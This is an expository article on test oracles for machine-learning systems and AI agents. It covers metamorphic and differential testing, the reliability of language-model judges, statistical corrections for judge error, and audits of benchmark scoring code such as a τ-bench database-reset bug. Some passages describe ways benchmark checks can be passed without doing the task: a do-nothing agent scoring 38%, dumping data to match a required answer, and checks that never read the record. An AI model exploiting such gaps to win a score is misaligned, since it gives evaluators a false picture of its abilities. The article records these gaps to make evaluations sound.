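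The researchers then used mutation testing to measure how many faults the relations could detect. The relations exposed 19 of 24 faulty versions of *k*-nearest neighbours (79%) and 20 of 26 faulty versions of Naive Bayes (77%). The paper reports about 91% for both because it excludes seven undetected versions as equivalent to the original under the tests used. In three of these, the tests never ran the altered statement. Such a fault could still affect someone who uses that part of the program, so the lower figures are fairer.

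The same experiment showed that a good accuracy score is weak evidence that the code is correct. One faulty version of *k*-nearest neighbours overwrote the sum of squared differences at each step instead of adding to it, so only the last attribute affected the distance. On the easiest simulated dataset, its error rate was 1.55%, compared with 0.06% for the correct program. A developer without the correct program's figure would probably have been pleased with 1.55%. Six relations exposed the fault. The most effective was that adding an attribute with the same value in every row should not change the answer. The answer changed in 27% of the test pairs, which makes sense because every distance becomes zero if the constant attribute comes last. Five faulty versions of Naive Bayes had the same error rate as the correct program to within rounding. The relations exposed all five, but no relation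 was violated in more than 2.4% of its test pairs, so testing only a few pairs could easily have missed the faults.

Dwarakanath and colleagues (2018) later extended the method to image classifiers in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*. They used changes such as reordering the training examples and rescaling the test data. Zhang and colleagues report that these relations found 71% of the bugs that Dwarakanath's team had injected. Like the figures for Weka, this one depends on which bugs were injected.

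### Relations that test the trained model

Several early studies of self-driving cars used the relation that a change in the weather should hardly change the steering angle. Somebody chose this requirement, since no theorem about neural networks implies it, and somebody also has to decide what "hardly" means. For example, a model might steer 4.0° to the left on a dry road and 5.5° when software adds light rain to the same picture. If the artificial rain looks enough like real rain, the model fails with a tolerance of 1° and passes with a tolerance of 2°.

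Chosen relations can still work well. Zhang and colleagues describe how Ramanagopal and colleagues tested self-driving systems by checking whether similar images received the same classification. Of the errors this test flagged in unlabelled data, 94% were real.

A relation of this kind goes wrong if the transformation changes the true answer. Take a classifier of handwritten digits and the relation that rotating an image should not change the answer. The source input is a 6, the transformation turns it upside down, and the follow-up input is now a 9. Three models might respond like this:

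| | Answer for the 6 | Answer for the rotated image | Verdict of the relation | True accuracy on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 9 | Fail | 2 of 2 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | Pass | 1 of 2 |
| Model C | 8 | 8 | Pass | 0 of 2 |

The relation rejects only the model that is right both times. The tester could limit the rotation to, say, 15°, which leaves a 6 recognisable, though choosing the limit is again a judgement. The tester could instead write a more specific relation, which requires a model that answers 6 for the upright image to answer 9 for the inverted one. Model A now passes and model B fails. The new relation doesn't apply to model C's answers.

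Changes that seem harmless can alter the right answer, even in formats designed for machines. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of a program that reads YAML, a text format for configuration files. The test was based on the assumption that spaces at the end of a file make no difference. They do make a difference in some blocks of text without a final line break, so the test raised false alarms. A language model tried to repair the test and eliminated the false alarms that fit the pattern in the example inputs, but others remained.

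*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) attributes this weakness to how testers get the relations, which is by guessing them, mining them from existing material or collecting them from crowd workers. The paper presents mathematical optimisation as a rare field with many provably valid relations. For instance, if a factory is allowed to use more of some material, its lowest possible cost cannot go up.

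### False alarms in tests of language models

Metamorphic testing suits language models in one respect, because text is plentiful and labels are expensive. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two. Its introductory example is a model that classifies a sentence's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. If the model instead returned a score for how positive the sentence is, the same change could correctly raise the score, so requiring the same output is valid for labels but doubtful for scores.

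Cho and colleagues measured how often such relations raise false alarms. They collected 191 relations from earlier research on language software and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging sentiment, identifying how two things in a text are related, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one test of whether a sentence followed from another, GPT-4 changed its answer when the input was only paraphrased. This showed that something was wrong, even without knowing which answer was right.

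The outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests on average, with a range from 0% to 80% across relations. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real failures and 38% to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, gives a range of 0% to 70% for false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. The sample took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 38% average gives rare kinds of violation as much weight as common ones and does not estimate the false-alarm rate for all violations together.

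Transforming the input was the most common source of false alarms. For example, a step meant to introduce a spelling mistake changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to ask about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could not reasonably be expected to understand. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The tool scored the similarity of two answers with a second, smaller language model, which sometimes failed to recognise that two differently worded answers both meant the answer was unknown. When the question was how Charles II was related to Charles I, it could treat "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, although both are true.

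The false-alarm rates resemble those in earlier tests of language software, which ranged from 0% to 57%. The three models are old, so the 18% is weak evidence about current ones. Better models would not necessarily make the method more precise. If 62 of 100 violations are real, the other 38 are false alarms. A better model might avoid three-quarters of the real violations but produce the same 38 false alarms, which would then make up roughly 70% of the remaining 54 or so violations.

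False alarms do less harm when they occur at a steady rate and a team uses the tests to compare versions of a system. Terragni recommends running the same tests after each change to the model or prompt and watching for a rise in the failure rate. Random variation between runs can also raise or lower this rate.

Language models can also write the relations. According to Zheng and colleagues, one method found all 44 relations that experts had identified for a nuclear-engineering-style program for thermal-hydraulic safety design, plus 24 more. The method used program runs and expert feedback to check its proposals. In an early study with ChatGPT, a large share of the proposed relations were vague, unjustified or wrong. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty may shift from producing relations to establishing which are valid.

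For agents, the wording of an answer often matters less than what the agent has done. One benchmark in the same survey therefore compares the final state of the environment. Two differently worded requests to book the same flight, for example, should each leave one booking in the system. Terragni suggests another relation, that running several agents in a different order should not change the final answer. This relation would hold only where the agents' tasks don't depend on each other.

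### Comparing several systems

Differential testing runs several comparable systems on the same input. If two programs implement the same algorithm, which allows only one output for each input, and their outputs differ, at least one program has a fault. Davis and Weyuker proposed this kind of check for "non-testable" programs in 1981.

Zhang and colleagues report two studies that found faults in machine-learning software by comparing implementations. Alebiosu and colleagues compared 7 implementations of Naive Bayes and found 16 faults, and compared 19 implementations of *k*-nearest neighbours and found 13. CRADLE, a tool by Pham and colleagues, runs trained networks on different deep-learning libraries, which supply the basic arithmetic and should all produce the same results. With 30 networks and three libraries, it detected 104 distinct inconsistencies and 12 bugs. One bug can cause many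 inconsistencies, so the lower number of bugs does not mean that the remaining inconsistencies were false alarms.

The condition that only one output is allowed does not always hold. Two correct implementations of *k*-nearest neighbours can return different labels for the tied case described above. Libraries may also add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding, so comparisons of their outputs need some tolerance.

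Two trained models usually don't meet the condition. Suppose two lesion classifiers learned from different photographs and are each 93% accurate. They could disagree on as many as 14% of new photographs even if both learning programs were free of faults. When a photograph has one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one output is wrong, but the developers already expected each model to be wrong 7% of the time. When several outputs are acceptable, as with steering angles, two models may disagree without either being wrong.

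DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, uses disagreement between models as its oracle. It searches for inputs on which several networks built for the same task behave differently, while trying to raise neuron coverage. Zhang and colleagues credit it with revealing thousands of incorrect behaviours in self-driving models. Calling them all incorrect assumes that whenever the networks differ, one of them is wrong. The search is a good way to find cases worth checking, but a person may still have to decide which network was right, if any was.

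The method also misses every error that the systems share. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, raise this objection both to differential testing in general, because separate programs can contain the same mistake, and to DeepXplore in particular. For two models that each choose between two classes, the size of the problem is easy to work out. If their error rates are *p* and *q*, and both are wrong on a share *s* of the inputs, they disagree on a share

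*d* = *p* + *q* − 2*s*

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of inputs and they disagree on 9.5%. If they share four-fifths of their errors, both are wrong on 4% and they disagree on only 2%. The second pair looks more reliable, although all four models are equally accurate. The tester can safely conclude that a pair's average error rate is at least half its disagreement rate.

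*Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (Guerriero, 2020) describes a small experiment that used agreement between networks as an oracle. Three networks classified handwritten digits, and the majority answer was treated as correct. In 20,000 tests, the first network's reliability was about 98.6% according to this oracle but 96.0% according to the labels, which is a difference between about 290 failures and about 800. Shared errors explain only part of this gap, because the oracle also counted the first network's answer as correct when all three networks disagreed.

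### Rules about the output alone

Some outputs can be identified as suspect without a second input or system. Zhang and colleagues describe two such checks, called output assertions, that Kang and colleagues devised for software that draws boxes around cars in video. One detects flickering, where a box disappears and then returns. In a video with 30 frames per second, a box present in frames 10 and 12 but missing in frame 11 would mean that the car had vanished for a thirtieth of a second. The other detects a box that contains other boxes, which suggests that the software has counted one car several times. Kang and colleagues also proposed rules for automatically correcting the output when an assertion fails.

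In Guerriero's example for a whole vehicle, the test fails if the proximity alarm is on and the car is moving faster than 0.1 km/h. The rule combines the learned component's output with a reading from an ordinary sensor, so it doesn't rely on the model being right about what is in the way.

Assertions take little enough computation to run on every frame, but they can flag correct output. A car can disappear briefly behind a signpost, and a car transporter has other cars inside its outline. Assertions also cover only the failures that somebody thought of, so a detector that never draws a box would pass the checks for flickering and nested boxes.

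### Why consistency is not correctness

The same weakness affects metamorphic relations. A lesion classifier that labels every photograph "harmless" satisfies any relation that requires the label to stay the same, whether the tester rotates the picture, brightens it or adds noise. Such relations are the most common type in the collection by Cho and colleagues.

Relations that require the answer to change would expose this classifier. In the same collection, for example, adding "not" to a sentence should reverse certain answers. But a two-class model that is always wrong, with an accuracy of zero, satisfies every valid relation of both types, because its answer changes exactly when the correct answer does.

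Real models also make consistent errors. Cho and colleagues used labelled datasets, so they could check whether the answer to the source input was right. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held although this answer was wrong according to the label. Some of these answers were probably acceptable, especially in the task of relating two things in a text, where several answers can be true. The result is clearer for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because there are only three possible answers and the tool can compare them exactly. There the answer to the source input was wrong in 29% of tests, and the relation held in about four-fifths of these. The relations also revealed failures that the source labels could not, because in 13% of tests the answer to the source input was right but the relation failed.

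Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to choose which inputs people should label. This saves work, but people who look only at violations will miss errors that don't violate any relation. Testers can look for these errors by also labeling some of the cases that pass. If a relation correctly says that twenty versions of a photograph show the same lesion, and the model gives the same answer for all of them, a single biopsy can show whether all twenty answers are right or wrong.

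## How far can people and language models be trusted as judges?

A biopsy can settle what a skin lesion is, but no comparable test exists for an advertising video or a floor plan. A client might accept many different versions, so no answer key can list them all. Testers can use metamorphic relations to find inconsistent answers, but not to distinguish good work from mediocre work. They therefore ask a person to judge each output, or use a language model instead.

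### Comparing an agent's work with a professional's

Judging is easier with an example of acceptable work to compare against. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides one for each of its 240 freelance projects, which come from fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the input files and the finished work of a human professional. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. An agent receives the brief and the files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept that the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's does. A project passes by majority verdict, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

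The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but they found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. An overall judgement avoids this problem and took only 11.4 minutes on average, but the standard then depends on each evaluator's idea of a reasonable client. A quick inspection is also more likely to catch a corrupted file than a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet.

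When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the six agents tested had automation rates ranging from 0.8% to 2.5%.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agreed on which few projects had succeeded. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree on 94% of them, because both would fail almost everything. If each passed a random 40%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94% agreement at that pass rate would be much stronger evidence. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the risk of false successes by auditing every piece of AI work that passed. They expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

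Evaluators found it harder to compare two agents. They could choose either agent or a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

### Where a verdict gets its authority

When an evaluator rejects a floor plan, the verdict may rest on the brief, the building regulations or the evaluator's taste. Mughal and Bilal organise their review of language-model oracles around the source of a verdict's authority, which they separate from the form of the oracle and the mechanism that applies it.

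Take a line of test code which asserts that the leap-year function returns "false" for 1900. The form is an assertion, and the mechanism is a computer running it. If a language model wrote the line from the documentation, its authority is the documented calendar rule. If the model wrote the same line from memory, its authority is only what the model learned in training. Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven sources and record the main one in each of 83 studies:

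| Source of authority | What a verdict on 1900 would rest on | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written calendar rule | 35 |
| Current implementation | What the function or its existing tests do now | 17 |
| Model's own knowledge | What a language model learned about leap years in training | 17 |
| Person | A criterion that somebody supplies for this judgement | 7 |
| Separate implementation | The answer of another calendar program | 5 |
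| Earlier version | The function's answer before the latest change | 2 |
| General expectations | Whether the function crashes or returns something other than true or false | 0 |

Suppose again that the leap-year function lacks the century rule and returns "true" for 1900. An oracle based on the specification rejects this answer. An oracle based on the current implementation accepts it because its standard is the faulty behaviour, though it would detect a later change to that behaviour. An earlier version helps only if it lacked the fault. General expectations don't help, since "true" is a well-formed answer. A separate implementation is useful to the extent that it is independent. If one language model writes several versions of the function based on the same mistaken rule, they will all return the same wrong answer.

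In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle reaches its verdict without a specification. Such oracles are useful because much code has no specification, but a programmer who disputes a verdict has less to check it against. Mughal and Bilal present their view of which sources deserve more trust as a conceptual claim, and they did not measure error rates by source. They accept that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested second implementation.

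The review covers language models used to test software and excludes studies that test language models themselves, so its figures don't show how developers test chatbots or agents. The distinction between source and mechanism still applies to such tests. "Language-model judge" describes only the mechanism. When a judge grades medical advice, the source of its criteria may be a hospital's written guideline, one doctor's list or only the model's training.

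### How well language-model judges match people

Mughal and Bilal also used a language model as a judge in their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 screened the titles and abstracts of 2,245 publications, kept 178 as possibly relevant and rejected 2,067. The two researchers then screened all 178 and a sample of 207 rejected ones, without seeing the model's decisions. They judged 114 of the 178 relevant, along with one of the 207. The model therefore kept too many, but this did little harm because people checked everything it kept. The paper reports that the model found 99.1% of the relevant publications in the checked set (114 of 115). Since the 207 were a tenth of the rejected publications, the model probably missed about ten relevant ones in total and found closer to 92% of them.

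Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if the two judges gave their verdicts independently, with each judge giving each verdict as often as it usually does. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Correcting agreement for chance, as kappa does, can completely change the conclusion. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a model judge's safety-risk labels with those of the person who wrote the test items. They matched in 72.2% of cases, but a judge that always gave the most common label would have matched in 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14, with a confidence interval that included zero. On the 11 responses the person had labelled risky, the judge never gave exactly the same label.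 The sample is small and the labels come from one person. However, the judge's prompt described the expected behaviour, which should have made its task easier.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle risks, provides a better-balanced comparison. Two experts independently scored 300 responses from one part of the benchmark and 100 from another, then resolved their disagreements to form a consensus. About half the responses in each set passed. Of the model judges, GPT-5 came closest to the consensus on both sets. In the set of 100, it passed 3 of the 51 responses that the experts had failed (5.9%), but with so few responses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

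The study compares the judges' agreement with the consensus to the two experts' agreement with each other, which favours the judges. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and discussion always leads them to the right verdict. Before discussion, they agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that is also right 90% of the time agrees with the consensus on 90%, so it looks better than the experts although it is no more accurate. A fairer comparison would score each person against a consensus reached by other people.

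Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether chat assistants notice time-sensitive safety risks. Its two automated judges agreed on 952 of 986 responses (κ = 0.93), but when one person audited model-assigned labels in another part of the study, kappa was only 0.53. The comparison is inexact because the two figures come from different sets of labels. Still, the judges' high agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other. They may share errors, as the image networks that learned from the same labels did.

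### Known biases

Some judges approve almost everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Under a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 accepted all the proposals that experts considered sound, but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models, but they show that a judge's error rates can depend heavily on its prompt. A tester who rewords the prompt needs to measure them again.

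Judges may also favour whichever answer they see first, or an answer that follows instructions closely but has few other merits. Another common worry is that a judge will favour text from its own developer's models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked for this with a judge that decided whether products recommended by language models existed in a shop's catalogue. The judge underestimated the share that existed by 4.1 percentage points for its own developer's model and 3.9 points for the other three models, which is no sign of favouritism. The judge was answering a factual question, so the result may not apply to judgements of style or quality.

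Testing tools have not solved these problems. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) examined three popular open-source tools and found that their model-based oracles were still unstable.

### Can models predict which research experts will prefer?

The choice of a research project is harder to judge than a safety response, since even experienced people may not know which project is the right one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

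In the first scores, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement across all the revised scores was 49%, but it was 68% among revised scores in which the researcher reported strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only these high-confidence scores, required a difference of at least two points between the proposals and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

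Other researchers would match the labels on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate comes from drawing a score for each proposal from a researcher who had not discussed it with the labeller, then checking whether the higher-scoring proposal matched the label. The two scores in a pair could come from different people, who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

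The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so 60% is only narrowly distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

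The models' failures were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to limit the effect. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

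A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how well experts or models can judge research at their best. It is weaker as an objection to comparing them, because both worked under tight limits.

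### What agreement means when experts disagree

A judge that always chose the better proposal would score below 100% on *TASTE*. Suppose that each pair has a better proposal, and that the labeller and the other researchers each identify it with probability *r*, independently of each other. They then agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)², which equals 77% if *r* is about 87%. A perfect judge would therefore match about 87% of the labels, and a model that matches 60% would be choosing the better proposal about 64% of the time.

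This calculation assumes that one proposal really is better. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time would probably have prevented many of these judging errors. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. There may be a right answer in these cases, but nobody knew it yet. In a further 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, and no experiment will show whose weights are correct.

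When the disagreement is about facts, testers can use results instead of expert opinion. Baig and colleagues mention earlier work that measures research taste by how experiments turned out. A model could do well on such a test and badly on *TASTE*, because predicting an experiment's result and predicting what researchers will like are different skills. A model that often disagrees with experts therefore does not necessarily have poor judgement.

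Even a single rater may consider more than one answer right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 50 would accept either. If they must choose one answer and those 50 all choose "no", then "no" wins 70 to 30 and becomes the official label. A judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong, although 80 people find "yes" reasonable and only 70 find "no" reasonable.

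The usual procedure rewards a judge for making the same choice as people when both answers seem acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the model that the usual procedure ranked best performed 34% worse than the one their method chose. Their analysis assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve indecision in the same way, which may not be true of real raters.

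### Correcting a judge with a human-checked sample

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how often a system succeeds. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the judge accepts a good output (its sensitivity), *q*₀ the probability that it rejects a bad one (its specificity) and θ the true share of good outputs. The judge accepts some good outputs and wrongly accepts some bad ones, so its pass rate is

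*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

If a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 80% of bad ones, an observed pass rate of 76% implies that (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 80% of the outputs are good. The earlier formula for wrong labels in a two-class task is the special case where both error rates are equal.

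*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this correction with a confidence interval. In practice *q*₁ and *q*₀ are unknown, so the tester estimates them by having people label a calibration sample and counting how often the judge agrees with them on the good outputs and on the bad ones. The correction applies only to the overall rate, not to individual verdicts. If the true rate were 67%, this judge would wrongly reject about 7 outputs in 100 and wrongly accept about 7 others, so its pass rate would be exactly right even though 13% of its verdicts were wrong.

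The formula also fails if the judge accepts good and bad outputs equally often, because its denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is then zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires it to be nonzero. A denominator near zero magnifies errors in the observed pass rate. For Llama 3.3 with the standard prompt in *SoundnessBench*, the denominator is 0.054, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate shifts the corrected rate by about 19 points. With the aggressive prompt, the denominator is 0.30, and the same error shifts the corrected rate by about 3 points.

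Small calibration samples cause similar problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to film recommendations with only three labelled examples of films missing from the catalogue, so the estimated specificity could only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, which is impossible for a true rate.

Another assumption is that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration sample and on the outputs being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a team needs this assumption to reuse one calibration for several models. Suppose a new model writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge rejects only 50% of them instead of 80%, while still passing 90% of correct answers. If the judge again passes 76% of all outputs, the old calibration again gives an estimate of 80% correct,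 but the true rate is (0.76 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 65%.

The same paper describes an alternative, PPI++, which uses fresh human labels for each model. It starts from the pass rate that people gave the checked sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge was more or less generous on the unchecked outputs:

θ = *Y* + λ(*p*ₜ − *p*ₛ)

The pass rate can be estimated as *Y* + λ(*p*ₜ − *p*ₛ), where *Y* is the human pass rate on a sample of outputs, *p*ₛ is the judge's pass rate on the same sample, *p*ₜ is the judge's pass rate on the other outputs, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce random error. If people pass 78% of the sample, the judge passes 74% of it and 76% of the rest, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 78% + 0.5 × (76% − 74%) = 79%.

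Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen outputs of one model, and the judge from the first example rates those and 1,000 more. If the true rate is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 7.4 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 4.4 with PPI++, and 5.5 with the 200 human verdicts alone. With this judge and a single model, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is thus less precise than one that ignores the judge. Having people check more outputs would not change that, because the estimate from human verdicts alone would also become more precise. The correction helps when the judge is more accurate, or when a team can safely reuse one calibration for many models.

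Neither method corrects errors by the people who label the sample. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have led people to agree with it. If it did, the judge looked more accurate than it was and the correction was too small.

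## How can the oracle itself be tested?

An oracle written as an ordinary script can have faults that stay hidden for a long time. Teams expect a language model judge to make mistakes and may check some of its verdicts, but they are less suspicious of a script because it looks objective. A programmer will investigate a failed test and may discover that the oracle was wrong, but nobody has a reason to investigate a run that the oracle wrongly accepts.

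### Scripted oracles in agent benchmarks

Many benchmarks for agents compare the state an agent leaves behind with a reference. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, compares the final contents of a database. SWE-bench, in which agents repair real open-source software, runs unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check what it does (both benchmarks are described in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 2026). Other benchmarks match the agent's answer against a recorded one.

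Each method can miss a failure. If a customer asks τ-bench's airline for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. This leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. Some tasks also require a particular text in the agent's reply, but if that text is "4", an agent can pass by printing all the data it can find. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, checks a change to a record by looking at the request the agent sent and never reads the record afterwards. The benchmark could therefore accept a request that had no effect.

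### Injecting faults into τ-bench's oracle

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, an October 2026 audit by Junjie Chen, treats τ-bench's oracle as a program to be tested. The oracle computes the correct final state of the database by resetting it and running a reference list of actions. Chen found that it never restores the agent's version afterwards. This does no harm in τ-bench's own software, which records the agent's result before the reset and doesn't read the database again. Chen's software, however, scored each conversation after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution. It therefore compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed the database check.

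Chen could not repeat the 4,320 conversations exactly, because the models' output varies between runs. Chen instead repeated the recorded tool calls on a clean database, and all 33,402 tool outputs matched the recording. After the correction, the number of conversations passing the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The faulty check had passed 97% of conversations, so it could hardly distinguish one agent from another. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place with 98.0% to third with about 64%, and Qwen3.7-Plus moved from second to first with 73.1%. The gap between them grew from 0.3 points, well within random error, to 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6.

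To find out whether tests could catch such faults, Chen wrote eight checks and then inserted seven kinds of defect into the oracle. This is mutation testing applied to the oracle. For each kind of defect, the table gives one check that exposed it.

| Defect in the oracle | A check that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | Scoring a conversation twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state |
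| Restores the database only if scoring succeeds | After an error during scoring, the oracle must restore the database and report the error |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | No actions may appear in the record after the conversation ends |
| Depends on which conversations it scored earlier | Scoring in a different order must give the same verdicts |
| Accepts everything | A conversation that accomplishes nothing must fail |
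| Ignores the database | A conversation with the right words but without the required changes must fail |
| Requires the exact text | An accepted alternative spelling must pass |

Chen tried 21 versions of these defects on the shop, the airline and a small artificial domain, 63 combinations in all. In 57 of them the altered oracle demonstrably behaved differently from the sound one, and the checks caught 54 of those. The checks missed the same version in all three domains, an oracle that suppresses its own errors. The check on error handling found no error to examine and recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. The repaired oracle passed every check. Chen designed both the defects and the checks, so 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of the share of unknown faults the checks would find.

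Even with a corrected oracle, the test set-up affected the results. One agent sometimes stalled, sending at least five nearly empty replies in a row without using a tool. In the shop domain, it stalled in 6.5% of conversations when the simulated customer wrote in English and 13.1% when the customer wrote in Chinese. In the airline domain, the rates were 9.7% for English and 4.3% for Chinese, so testing only one domain would have led to the wrong general conclusion about the effect of Chinese. The customer's language made no clear difference to overall success in either domain. Translating the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese reduced stalling in the shop from 9.8% to 1.8% and raised success by 5.6 points, though Chen could not rule out that the models had changed between some of the runs.

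The method did not transfer to AppWorld, another benchmark that judges agents by the final state. To confirm that an oracle accepts a correct solution, a tester must know the state that solution produces. AppWorld constructs this state only inside its own software, and Chen could not reconstruct it from the logs. Three of the 21 tasks set aside for the trial seemed usable, but only because the reconstruction was faulty. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. Other benchmark builders could avoid this problem by letting outsiders run and score a reference solution.

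An oracle can also fail to run. τ-bench scores a conversation only after it formally ends, and otherwise records a zero. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that the Generalist agent set-up reached a formal ending in only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for a rival. Replaying the Generalist's actions on 41 airline tasks raised its accuracy from 30% to 43%, while the rival's barely changed. Most of the gain came from tasks whose correct solution leaves the database unchanged. Such tasks are also why the do-nothing agent scored 38%, so the corrected score may be too generous.

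### When the expected value moves with the fault

Chen's scoring software could not fail an agent on the database check because both sides of the comparison came from the same place. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes a less obvious case in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly around a loop shaped like a racetrack, whose width should be twice the radius of their turns. In simplified form, the test of this width was:

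```python
expected = 2 * turn_radius(aircraft.speed)
assert 0.94 * expected <= measured_width <= 1.06 * expected
```

Suppose an aircraft should fly at 230 knots in a loop 4 nautical miles wide, but a fault in the simulator's speed table makes it fly at 200 knots. The loop's width depends on the square of the speed, so it shrinks to about 3 nautical miles. The test calculates the expected width from the aircraft's actual speed, also gets 3 nautical miles, and passes despite the fault.

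In general, if a fault multiplies both the measured value *m* and the expected value *e* by *k*, the ratio that the test checks doesn't change:

*km* / *ke* = *m* / *e*

More test inputs would not help, because this holds for every input. Canedo repaired the test by calculating the expected width from the published speed for the aircraft's altitude, using code separate from the simulator:

```python
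expected = 2 * spec_radius(spec_speed(altitude))
```

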